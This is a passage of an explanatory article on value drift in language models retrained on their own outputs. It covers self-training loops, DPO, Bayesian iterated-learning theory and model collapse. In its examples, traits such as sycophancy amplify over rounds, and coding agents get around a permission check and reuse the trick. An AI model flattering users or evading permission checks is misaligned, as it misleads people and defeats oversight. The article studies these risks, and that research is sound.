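# Value drift from training AI systems on their own outputs

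## How a model comes to be trained on its own outputs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its predictions fit the text they train it on. People wrote nearly all the text used to train the earliest language models. Developers now add text written by language models, including answers to questions, corrections of earlier answers, and verdicts on which of two answers is better. In a self-training loop, a model's outputs become training data for that model or its successor over more than one round. In each round, the model generates text, the developers may select from it, and they then train on the result.

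The safety question is whether such loops change a model's values. If a model's answers slightly flatter its users, the next model learns from those answers. Over ten rounds the flattery might grow, stay the same or disappear. Value drift is an unintended change in such tendencies that builds up over rounds.

### The parts of a loop

Every loop starts from a language model whose weights already make some outputs more likely than others. These tendencies are the model's prior, the statistical term for the biases a learner has before it is trained on the data in question.

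The model then needs prompts, and the choice of prompts affects which tendencies can appear in the data. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained models on their own outputs, using open-ended requests for advice on work, health and personal dilemmas. They had the impression that such prompts make a trait more likely to grow because they give it more opportunity to appear. A loop that used only arithmetic prompts would give flattery far fewer opportunities. It might still give some, because in earlier work a belief passed from one model to another through data that never mentioned it.

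In many loops, a judge scores or picks the outputs that become training data. The judge can be the model itself, another model, a person, or a program that checks answers. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take part in their own improvement, distinguishes a judge that goes wrong because its criteria shift over time from one that stays fixed but has a bias. If the developers also revise the judge using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse from round to round.

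The training step changes the model's weights. Outside data is anything that comes from beyond the loop, such as human writing or human ratings, and a loop may include a lot of it or none.

In a prompt from Roe and colleagues, a user has received a bonus at work and asks how to use it well. Their example of a misaligned answer is to put the whole sum into one technology start-up. Suppose a model gives that advice in 10 answers out of 100 and something more cautious in the other 90. If the developers train the next model on all 100 answers and it imitates them perfectly, it will also recommend the start-up 10 times in 100. But suppose a judge biased towards bold advice first discards half of the cautious answers and none of the reckless ones. The training set shrinks to 55 answers, 10 of them reckless, and a perfect imitator recommends the start-up 18 times in 100. If the same judge filters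 each new model's answers, the share rises to 31 per cent in the next round and 47 per cent in the one after. The numbers are invented, and no real model imitates perfectly, but the example shows how a judge with a constant bias can make a tendency keep growing when copying alone would have left it level.

### The main families

The simplest loop is imitation, in which the model answers a set of prompts and the developers train on the answers much as they would on human ones. They may filter the answers first, for instance by asking the same question many times and keeping only the answer most attempts agree on. Imitation can also happen unintentionally, because models write a growing share of the text on the web and developers train later models on web text. Theorists also use pure imitation over many rounds to study model collapse, the loss of rare outputs and of variety.

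In self-judged preference training, a model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge model compares them. Training then makes answers like the winner more likely and answers like the loser less likely. In self-rewarding models, the same model writes and grades the answers.

In self-play, one copy of the model poses a problem or mounts an attack, another copy tries to solve the problem or resist the attack, and the outcome provides the training signal. When fixed rules determine the outcome, as when a program runs code to check whether it works, part of the judging happens outside the model.

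In iterated distillation, developers first build a system stronger than the current model, for example by having many copies of the model work together for a long time. They then train a single model to imitate that system using less compute, and repeat the process with the new model.

Another family is model-written alignment data, which is used to train values directly. A model writes examples of good conduct, ranks answers by how well they fit a set of principles, or, in constitutional training, criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of a written document. Developers intend this training to change values, whereas in the other families a change in values would be a side effect of training for something else. The risk is that values change in ways the developers did not intend.

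### Imitating answers and preferring answers

Most experiments on value drift use one of two training steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to imitate example answers. It adjusts the weights so that the model gives each word of an example answer a higher probability, given the prompt and the preceding words. SFT has no signal that marks an answer as bad, so the model learns to imitate every example, whatever its quality.

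Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. Before it, developers who wanted to train on preferences usually went the long way round: they collected comparisons between answers, fitted a separate reward model to predict them, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for straying from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can pursue the same objective without the reward model. The best possible model under that objective is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Turn this around, and an answer's reward is a matter of how far the model has raised or lowered its probability relative to the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison of two answers to the same prompt involves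 only the difference between their rewards, so the extra term cancels. That leaves this loss, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it. The gain g(y) compares the two on a logarithmic scale. It is zero before training and rises as the model's probability for the answer increases relative to the reference's. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the expectation averages over all the pairs in the data. The loss falls as the chosen answer's gain increases relative to the rejected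 answer's.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The adjustment is largest for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause a model to degenerate.

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. With β at 0.1, the weight on a pair starts at one half and falls to one tenth only when the probability of the chosen answer, relative to that of the rejected one, has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The factor is so large because the probability of an answer is a product over all its words. Spread over two hundred words, it comes to about 12 per cent a word. A small β therefore lets the model move a good deal away from the reference model in a single round.

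DPO also needs rejected answers. In the main DPO experiment of Roe and colleagues, the chosen answers come from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Each round therefore trains the model to be more like its latest version and less like its first. SFT on the newest model's answers trains it only to be more like the latest version.

### Restarted and continual loops

At the start of each round, the developers choose which weights to train. In a restarted loop, they go back to the same original model every time, so only data passes between rounds. In a continual loop, they train the previous round's weights further, so the weights carry over too.

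The restarted loop should be steadier than the continual one because each new model starts again from the original weights, and one round of training can move it only so far, whatever the data contains. In a continual loop, the changes from each round can add up. The reference model in DPO does not necessarily prevent this. Roe and colleagues reset the reference at the start of every round to the model they were about to train, so the penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but not how far it moved in total.

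Their results fit that expectation. Under continual DPO, planted traits reliably grew, and when the experimenters restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. But continuing from the previous round's weights does not by itself guarantee drift. *Break Step* (2026), a study of models trained repeatedly on their own text, compared the two kinds of loop on one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B. By the third round, the continual chain matched the restarted chain on a measure of variety and on perplexity (how badly a language model predicts a text), and both measures then stayed level to the fifth round. That study trained the model by imitation, with no rejected answer to push away from, and neither measure tracks values. Together, the findings suggest that the type of loop matters most when the training step itself pushes the model in a particular direction.

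A developer can combine the two approaches. It might train a new model from scratch on data that includes the old model's writing, then put that model through several rounds of preference training, each starting from the model the previous round produced.

### What counts as a value, and as drift

In this research, a "value" is a stable tendency in what a model favours or does, which experimenters measure by the model's behaviour on test questions. The term implies nothing about what, if anything, the model cares about. Experimenters usually call a tendency a "trait" when they give it to a model on purpose.

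Roe and colleagues tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares and superstitious optimism. For each trait, they trained a seed model on a small set of texts that displayed it, then started the loop from that model. After every round, they asked the current model twelve questions per trait and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's at any point from the fourth round on, a margin meant to exclude noise in the ratings.

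The rule is sensible but has gaps. It would miss a trait that rose slowly by ten points, yet count one that rose sharply in the fourth round and then disappeared. Roe and colleagues also concede that twelve questions cannot cover every way a trait might show. They had the answers rated for coherence as well, with good reason, since in one run the model reached roughly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by producing little except lucky emojis. It is not obvious whether to call that a stronger value or a broken model, and a trait score alone could not distinguish the two.

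Quintin Pope, in a research agenda developed with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, noted that fixed test sets only help with dimensions that somebody has already thought of. The agenda proposes sampling many conversations from the model before and after training, using an algorithm to group them by topic and attitude, and checking which groups come mostly from the later model. If 90 per cent of the texts in a group of positive remarks about geese come from the retrained model, training may have made it fonder of geese. Pope acknowledges that such groups often form around quirks of phrasing, and that a single group can contain opposite sentiments.

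Over the rounds a trait can strengthen (amplification), stay roughly level (persistence, which Roe's group calls maintenance) or fade (decay). Only amplification and decay count as drift. If a model scores 40 for sycophancy both before the loop begins and after ten rounds, it has a flaw, possibly a serious one, that the loop has neither removed nor made worse. Someone who tests only the final model can't tell whether the sycophancy grew during retraining or was there from the start, and may wrongly blame the retraining.

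Scores from the first and last rounds alone don't show whether repetition caused the drift. A rise from 40 to 60 could come in small steps, which is the worry with a loop, or entirely in the first round, in which case repetition added nothing. For this reason, Gong and colleagues insist on examining the intermediate states. They also warn that the same failure in several successors does not show that one passed it to the next, since all of them may have it from a common source. This confusion is especially likely with restarted loops, where every round begins from the same weights, so a flaw in those weights will reappear whether or not the training data carries it. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison, such as the same starting model after equally long training on neutral text.

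Gong and colleagues illustrate the difference between a one-off failure and a lasting one with two coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision. Both agents find the same trick for getting around a permission check, so the first incident looks equally bad for each. One agent uses the trick and retains nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it again in later work. A model trained on that work may inherit the trick.

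The definition of drift also excludes changes that somebody chose. If developers use a loop to make a model more honest and its honesty scores go up, that isn't drift, because they intended the change. Some cases are less clear. For example, users who consistently reward agreeable answers have in a sense chosen each small step towards sycophancy, but they have hardly chosen the end result.

### The early worry

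By 2022 researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and Google Brain were all working on ways to train language models with text or feedback from language models. Commentators on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, warned that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify flaws in its abilities or alignment. Researchers in other branches of machine learning had trained systems on cheap, imperfect labels since the 1960s, and they knew that self-training could magnify a model's shortcomings. The commentators also conceded that recent experiments with language models had found more benefit than harm in model feedback. They favoured keeping people central to the process, for example by having a model criticise an answer while a person makes the final judgement.

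Pope's agenda proposed a mechanism for this drift. Suppose developers have a model clean its own training data by removing texts that it rates as factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it will tend to keep hostile texts about the group and remove favourable ones. The next model learns from the skewed data, becomes more biased, and cleans the data in turn. Pope extended the argument from prejudice to any mildly held preference or belief, and listed value drift over repeated self-retraining among the problems to solve. According to Pope, developers train models to satisfy people in single interactions, and nothing in that training teaches a model to recover once its values have begun to drift.

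The argument seems right that drift is possible, but it gives little indication of how likely drift is. The example depends on a biased filter that is applied again in every round. Without the filter, the only source of drift would be the model's errors in copying its own outputs. The example also assumes that each new model absorbs most of the added bias and that there is too little outside data to correct it, and the post offers no measurements of either. The evidence against drift is no more decisive, because a model can improve on every test its developers run over one or two rounds while still drifting slowly in a direction that none of those tests cover.

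### What the laboratories disclose

The practice has since become common. Roe and colleagues observe that almost all modern language models go through preference training, and that earlier models write or rank the candidate answers used in it. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new "constitution" setting out the values and conduct it wants from Claude. According to the announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce many kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible answers and answers in line with the constitution's values, all of which Anthropic can use to train future versions of Claude. Fortune (2026) similarly described the method as one in which the model critiques and revises its own responses during training.

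The companies' documents for particular models partly confirm this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources of training data. It also mentions human workers who help through preference selection, so the training still includes input from people outside the loop. Under European Union rules, developers must also fill in a public template on their training data, with entries for synthetic data and user data, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model confirms that the company used synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market. The company may also train on users' chats, where users allow this, and on data from its employees' use of internal models. Chats normally include the model's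 replies, so training on them could be another way a model's outputs reach its successors.

OpenAI's filings bear on the difference between restarted and continual loops. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) state that neither model is a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. If this is accurate, neither model received weights from an earlier release, and anything they inherited from one came through data or through the decisions of the people who built them. The statement does not establish how many rounds of continual training took place within the development of each model.

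Outsiders have little information on that point or on most others that matter for drift. Anthropic answered the European template's question about which models on the market generated the synthetic data by listing kinds of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, without naming any. *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab's outside assessment of Anthropic's summary, finds that the company generally describes its training data only at a high level. These filings show that Anthropic's models help write the training data for their successors, but not what share of the data they write or which judge selects it.

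## What theory predicts when each learner learns from the last

Linguists and psychologists studied this kind of loop in people long before anyone trained a language model on its own text, and they call it iterated learning. Someone acquires a language, a song or a stereotype by observing others who acquired it in the same way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the experimental method goes back at least to Frederic Bartlett, who asked people to reproduce a picture or a story from memory and showed each reproduction to the next person. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) recounts that one of his chains began with an owl, which had become a cat twenty drawings later. In a more recent experiment, people redrew from memory a cloud of points that fell along a descending line. After nine reproductions the line was rising, and chains that began with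 a random cloud ended with the same rising line.

The people in these chains seem to have influenced the outcome more than the starting picture did. If self-training loops work the same way, the long-run result depends mostly on the leanings all the models share and little on what the first model learned. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out conditions under which this happens.

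Their chain has one learner per round. A learner receives data d from its predecessor, infers a hypothesis h about what produced them, and uses h to produce data for the next learner. For Griffiths and Kalish, h is a language and d a set of utterances, but h could equally be a habit of flattering people and d a set of answers. All learners share one prior, P(h). Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading it as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis: the higher the prior, the less evidence it takes. The learners also know how likely each hypothesis is to produce any given data, P(d | h), and they combine the two by Bayes' rule:

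$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d) = \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has seen the data. The learner must then choose one hypothesis. A sampler picks at random in proportion to the posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.7 seven times in ten. A maximiser always picks the most probable hypothesis.

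### Why a chain of samplers ends at the prior

Suppose the chain has already reached the prior, so that the current learner holds each hypothesis h with probability P(h). The data it produces then follow P(d), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The next learner samples from its posterior, and the probability that it adopts h is

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}\,P(d) = P(h)\sum_d P(d \mid h) = P(h)$$

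The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data sets under any one hypothesis add up to 1. The prior is therefore a fixed point, meaning another round leaves it unchanged.

A chain that starts elsewhere also comes to follow the prior, provided that every hypothesis has some chance of producing any data set. The reason can be seen by running two chains side by side, one starting from a particular hypothesis and the other from a random draw from the prior. In every round there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that the learners in both chains adopt the same hypothesis. From then on both chains face identical odds, so they can use the same random draws and stay together. The chance that they have still not met shrinks towards zero with more rounds. Since the second chain has followed the prior from the start, the first must eventually follow it too.

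Griffiths and Kalish require slightly less than this. A chain only has to be able to get from any hypothesis to any other eventually, without cycling on a fixed schedule. Where that fails, the starting hypothesis can have a permanent effect. For example, if two languages share no utterances and speakers never make mistakes, no learner will switch from one to the other.

Samplers converge to the prior, intuitively because the starting data enter the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner. The amount of data passed between rounds affects how long samplers take to converge, but not where they end up. A single chain of samplers keeps switching between hypotheses indefinitely, and only the share of time it spends on each one comes to match the prior.

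### A worked example

In a hypothetical chain, each learner sees one answer, infers whether its author is a flatterer or a frank speaker, and then behaves as that type. All learners have a prior of 0.6 for the flatterer and 0.4 for the frank speaker. A flatterer's answer is flattering 90 per cent of the time, and a frank speaker's is frank equally often. This is a special case of a two-language example that Griffiths and Kalish solve in general.

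After a flattering answer, the probability that the author is a flatterer is (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 0.93. After a frank answer, it is 0.14. A sampler with a flattering predecessor therefore becomes a flatterer with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or 0.85. With a frank predecessor, the probability is 0.22. When 60 per cent of learners are flatterers, about nine in every hundred switch in each direction, so the share stays at 60 per cent. If the chain starts with a frank speaker, the chance that the learner is a flatterer is 22 per cent after one round, 54 per cent after five and 59 per cent after ten.

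Chains of maximisers settle at a different level. After a frank answer, the probability of the flatterer is 0.14, which is below one half, so a maximiser who sees one becomes frank. A maximiser who sees flattery becomes a flatterer. The prior never changes these decisions, and frank learners and flatterers each give a misleading answer one time in ten, so the chain settles at 50 per cent flatterers. It would do so even with a prior of 0.85.

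If answers are only 55 per cent reliable, a learner that sees a frank answer still puts the probability of a flatterer at 0.55, so every maximiser becomes a flatterer whatever it sees. This happens whenever reliability is below 60 per cent, the level at which one frank answer exactly offsets the prior. The share of flatterers among samplers still settles at 0.6.

The number of answers per round matters as well, and not in a simple way:

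| Reliability of each answer | Answers per round | Flatterers, if learners sample | Flatterers, if learners maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 2 | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 55% | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 55% | 3 | 60% | 90% |

The jump at two answers comes from ties. When one answer is flattering and the other is frank, they cancel out and the learner falls back on its prior. Three answers can't tie, and at 90 per cent reliability the learner always follows the majority. Griffiths and Kalish saw a similar dependence on the amount of data in a simulation with 260 possible languages. Maximisers who heard one or two utterances spoke only languages that the prior favoured, and other languages began to appear once they heard three.

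The same mild preference can thus come out mirrored, ignored or exaggerated, depending on how learners choose and how much they see.

### A claim of guaranteed amplification

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this framework to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (NeurIPS 2024) and reached a more alarming conclusion. Each round has three phases. In the imitation phase, a new agent with the shared prior updates on its predecessor's data. In the interaction phase, it uses what it has learned to perform a task, which rules out hypotheses that don't work. In the transmission phase, it generates data from the most probable remaining hypothesis.

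They state in Proposition 1 that after enough rounds the agents put all their probability on a single hypothesis. That hypothesis is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local maximum, among the hypotheses the interaction phase allows. They describe bias in the prior as "guaranteed" to grow from generation to generation unless the interaction phase blocks it.

A simulation repeated from earlier work on human language illustrates the interaction phase. Simulated agents have four words for four objects: a red circle, a blue circle, a red box and a blue box. Their prior favours naming schemes with short descriptions, and the one with the shortest description uses a single word for everything. Without an interaction phase, that useless scheme takes over. When the agents must also identify objects from each other's words, this task eliminates ambiguous schemes, and the chain settles on systematic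 ones that use one part of the word for colour and another for shape.

The proof assumes maximisers, and it assumes that each round passes on enough data for the sample to reflect the hypothesis behind it. If each agent receives m pieces of data from a predecessor with hypothesis h_old, it chooses the h that makes this quantity largest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(d \mid h_{\text{old}})}\big[\log P(d \mid h)\big] + \frac{1}{m}\log P(h)$$

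The expectation measures how well h accounts for the predecessor's data, and the other term favours hypotheses with higher prior probability. Ren and colleagues point out that the procedure resembles expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and re-estimating what generated them. Here there are no outside observations, so the method can only move towards hypotheses that the prior favours. An interaction phase amounts to setting the prior to zero for every hypothesis it excludes.

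In the flattery example, the outcome depends heavily on these assumptions. Samplers do not amplify the bias. Maximisers that see a single answer at 90 per cent reliability lose the bias altogether, though Ren and colleagues could fairly reply that one answer is not enough data.

But more data can also keep the chain stuck where it started, because the expectation is largest when h equals h_old and the prior's influence shrinks as m grows. For the successor of a frank speaker at 90 per cent reliability, switching to flattery lowers the expectation by about 1.76 and gains at most 0.41 from the prior, so the idealised chain stays frank even though the prior favours flattery. At 55 per cent reliability the expectation falls by only 0.02, so the chain switches with up to 20 answers per round but stays frank with 21 or more. Griffiths and Kalish had noted that expectation-maximisation can stop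 at an inferior hypothesis when the hypotheses form a discrete set. The phrase "stationary point" technically covers that outcome, but a chain stuck on the less favoured hypothesis has hardly amplified the bias. Ren and colleagues themselves remark that too much data per round slows the change.

Amplification is much more plausible when a tendency comes in degrees. If an agent can flatter slightly more than its predecessor, the penalty for a small shift is proportional to the square of the shift, while the gain from the prior is proportional to the shift itself. Some shift towards what the prior favours therefore always gives a net gain, and the shifts add up over many rounds. Many of the tendencies that matter in a language model, such as how much it flatters or how long its answers are, seem to come in degrees.

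Proposition 2 is meant to connect the theory to actual models. It concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Ren and colleagues argue that if the examples come from a copy of the same model, the model in effect selects the most probable hypothesis and then generates from it, so it behaves as a maximiser. This is because the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that generated the examples as they accumulate. That seems right, but a posterior this concentrated no longer depends on the prior. The condition that turns a sampler into a maximiser is therefore much the same as the one that makes a learner copy its predecessor faithfully, which involves no amplification.

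### When learners differ or the chain is open

Both results require every learner to have the same prior, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists what happens when learners have different biases as an open question. Ren and colleagues think learners only need to be biased in the same direction, and they report that their predictions held in chains that mixed models from different developers. A restarted loop meets the requirement fairly well because every learner starts from the same weights.

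In a continual loop, each learner starts from its predecessor's posterior and updates on one new answer generated from that posterior. In the example, a learner that gives flattery a probability of 0.6 moves to either 0.93 or 0.14. The average across chains stays at exactly 0.6 in every round, but each chain drifts at random until it is practically certain of one type, and nothing pulls it back. Sixty per cent of chains end up locked into flattery and forty per cent into frankness.

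The result changes again when learners have several teachers. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, gave samplers data from several members of the previous generation, much as a model trained on web text learns from many earlier models. With a prior of 0.6 for the favoured language, an error rate of 5 per cent and three utterances per learner, one language always took over. The favoured language ended with 98 per cent of the population if it began with more than about 45 per cent; otherwise the other language won. When the two languages began with equal shares, a prior of only 0.51 was enough for the favoured one to reach 98 per cent. This happens because Smith's learners must choose a single language to explain a mixed sample, so they pick the more common one more often than its share of the data warrants. Smith allows that learners who realised their data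 came from several speakers might behave differently. A language model can also blend styles, so it is under less pressure than these learners to pick one.

In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) objected that people talk about a world that has its own structure. Griffiths and Kalish assume that the events people describe give a learner no evidence about which language is in use. Perfors and Navarro showed that if learners do treat events as evidence, the chain settles approximately at the expected posterior, which is what learners would believe on average after seeing the events but before hearing anyone describe them. Their derivation assumes that each learner sees a representative sample of events.

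They also tested the idea on people, who passed on invented words for 36 squares of varying size and shade. The words came to mark size when the sizes fell into two clusters, and shade when the shades did. The contrast was large, though each condition had only two chains of twenty people. In a self-training loop, prompts take the place of events. Even if a model wrote every answer in its training set, the prompts could still bring in outside influence if they came from users. But a stream of requests for reassurance might well favour flattery in every round.

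The last exception concerns time. Chazelle and Wang proved that samplers can hold on to their first hypothesis indefinitely if each round brings slightly more data than the one before. To keep it with probability at least 1 − ε in every round, it is enough for round t to pass on

$$m_t = \frac{4}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{n\,t}{\varepsilon\,p}$$

pieces of data, where n is the number of hypotheses, p the prior of the first one, and δ a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different its data look from those of its nearest rival. To keep a frank speaker frank with 95 per cent probability at 90 per cent reliability, the formula gives 29 answers in the first round, 44 in the tenth and 72 in the thousandth. At 55 per cent reliability it gives about 1,840 in the first round alone.

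Their bounds are just as informative about a training set of constant size. With 30 answers per round at 90 per cent reliability, the chance that a frank speaker's successor turns to flattery is below one in a million. Such a chain does eventually converge to the prior, but only after more rounds than any developer will run. Over a few rounds, a tendency that shows clearly in the data should persist.

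### Whether language models are Bayesian learners

All of this describes ideal learners. Griffiths and Kalish mention that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as a form of maximising, which would make amplification possible. Ren and colleagues concede that training on weights does not strictly follow Bayes' rule, partly because developers usually stop before a model has fully learned its data. They argue that any method that makes a predecessor's outputs more likely pushes in the same direction. That may be so, but the example depended on fine details of how learners choose, which a rough resemblance to Bayes' rule does not determine.

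In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) asked whether models behave as samplers when they learn from their prompts. In one task, a model sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses and predicts the number in a hundred. A program then simulates ten new tosses at the predicted rate and shows the model the result, and the cycle repeats. Earlier researchers had used chains like this to uncover a model's prior and found a strange one, in which each coin lands nearly always heads or nearly always tails.

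Cui and Yu offered a simpler explanation, in which the procedure itself would produce the extremes, without a prior that favors them. Suppose the model only scales up what it sees and answers 70 when shown 7 heads in ten tosses. The simulated tosses add random error, so eventually a run of ten comes up all heads or all tails. The model then predicts 100 or 0, and every later run gives the same result.

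The test varied the starting number, because the end point of a chain of samplers should not depend on it. For GPT-4o-mini the end point did depend on the start, much as simple scaling would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same place whatever the start, and not at the two extremes. GPT-4o drifted to all heads every time, apparently because it avoided predicting zero. In a second task, about life expectancy, no model's end point depended on its start. These are two small tasks on models from 2024, with no training on weights, so they provide little evidence about what a retrained model does today. But they make it hard to believe that language models as a class sample or maximise, since one model could look like a sampler in one task and not in the other.

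### From languages to values

Griffiths and Kalish extend their conclusion to legends, religious concepts and social norms, which they expect will come to fit the biases of the people who pass them on. The conclusion reasonably extends to a model's values too, as long as those values show in its outputs. In a restarted loop that carries little data about a given trait, the theory predicts that the trait will fade if it is foreign to the original model, and survive or grow if the original model already leans towards it. Experimenters can test this by planting a trait in a model and retraining the model on its own outputs.

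If flattery comes to dominate, though, concluding from that alone that the prior favoured it risks a circular explanation, and the coin-tossing chains show how wrong that inference can be. Researchers need to estimate the prior separately. For human language, Griffiths and Kalish recommend studying which languages a given learning method picks up most easily, instead of running a chain and inferring the bias from its final state. The equivalent for a model would be to count how many examples it takes to train the original model into flattery and how many to train it into frankness. If frankness takes far more, a restarted loop with little relevant data per round should move towards flattery. With thousands of clear examples in every round, the same theory predicts almost no movement over any number of rounds a developer is likely to run.

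## What theory predicts for repeated retraining without selection

Griffiths and Kalish gave every learner in their chains a prior, which influenced every round. Most mathematical models of model collapse omit the prior. In these models, each learner fits the data it receives as closely as it can, generates a new data set and passes all of it to the next learner. Any change over the rounds must therefore come from errors in the fitting.

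### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose a rater scores a model's answers for bluntness on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For this example, the curve is the whole model. In each round it generates n scores, and the next model is the Gaussian under which those n scores are most probable. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood fitting, and SFT rests on the same principle. For a Gaussian, the new mean is the average of the scores, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that mean:

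$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu_{t+1})^2$$

Both estimates are slightly off. The average of 100 scores almost never falls exactly on the mean of the model that produced them. It misses by a random amount with variance σ_t²/n, and the next model starts from wherever it landed. The scores also lie a little closer to their own average than to the model's true mean, so the fitted variance comes out too small, on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Over t rounds this gives

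$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^t \sigma_0^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_t) = \sigma_0^2\Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^t\Big]$$

With 100 scores per round, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each round, to about 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts randomly, and the variance of its displacement reaches 63 per cent of the original variance after 100 rounds and eventually approaches 100 per cent.

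The two quantities always add up to σ_0². A score picked at random from the training set is a random draw from the previous model, so refitting cannot change its total variance across all possible runs of the loop. Retraining turns variety among one model's answers into variety among the models that different runs would produce. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that the same balance holds when the training set keeps all earlier data and adds new human data.

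In the table, the shift is the standard deviation of the mean's displacement, in points on the bluntness scale.

| Rounds | Expected variance left, 100 scores a round | Shift of the mean | Expected variance left, 10,000 scores a round | Shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.0 | 99.99% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 90% | 3.1 | 99.9% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 8.0 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10.0 | 95% | 2.2 |

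If bluntness counts as a value, the loop changes it in a way nobody planned. If many developers ran the loop separately from the same model, the average bluntness across all their models would still be about 50. But each model would settle at its own level, with almost no variation in bluntness among its answers. A model's mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks, until it stops, and nothing pulls it back to 50. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 such chains with 100 samples per round. The standard deviation went to zero in every chain, and the means settled at different values.

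Experimenters could test whether drift comes from sampling error or from a bias in the model or the training by repeating a loop with different random seeds. Sampling error should make the runs drift in different directions, while a bias should make them drift in the same direction.

Drift can accumulate through the data even when each round restarts from the base model. In the Gaussian example, only data passes from one round to the next, and the mean still drifts. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of collapse in language models, notes that restarting prevents cumulative drift in the weights. However, a restart limits drift only to the extent that training leaves the new model close to the original weights, as a prior would.

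### Habits that are either present or absent

In the earlier example of financial advice, 10 answers in 100 were reckless at the start, and a perfect imitator keeps the share at 10 per cent only on average. A model that gives reckless advice with probability 0.1 may well produce 7 or 13 such answers in its next 100, and its successor then adopts that share. The share keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent, where it stays, because a model can't generate examples of a kind of answer it never gives. Suresh and colleagues show that the chance of ending at 100 per cent equals the starting share, so in this example one chain in ten ends up giving only reckless advice and the other nine stop giving it.

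These changes are very slow when data sets are large. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With 10,000 answers a round for ten rounds, the bluntness score would typically shift by only 0.3 points, so sampling error alone seems unlikely to explain a large, rapid change in a common tendency.

Rare behaviour is much more likely to disappear. With 10,000 answers a round, their formula implies that a habit seen in ten answers has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds, and one seen in a single answer about 16 per cent. If a model needs a kind of caution only once in 10,000 conversations, it could easily lose that caution through repeated imitation alone while keeping its common habits.

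### The founding results on model collapse

Two groups established model collapse as a research topic in work that began to circulate in 2023. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) defined it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next model. In early collapse, a model loses the rare outputs at the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. The researchers attribute the process to three sources of error: too few samples, a family of models too limited to match the data, and a training procedure that misses the best fit.

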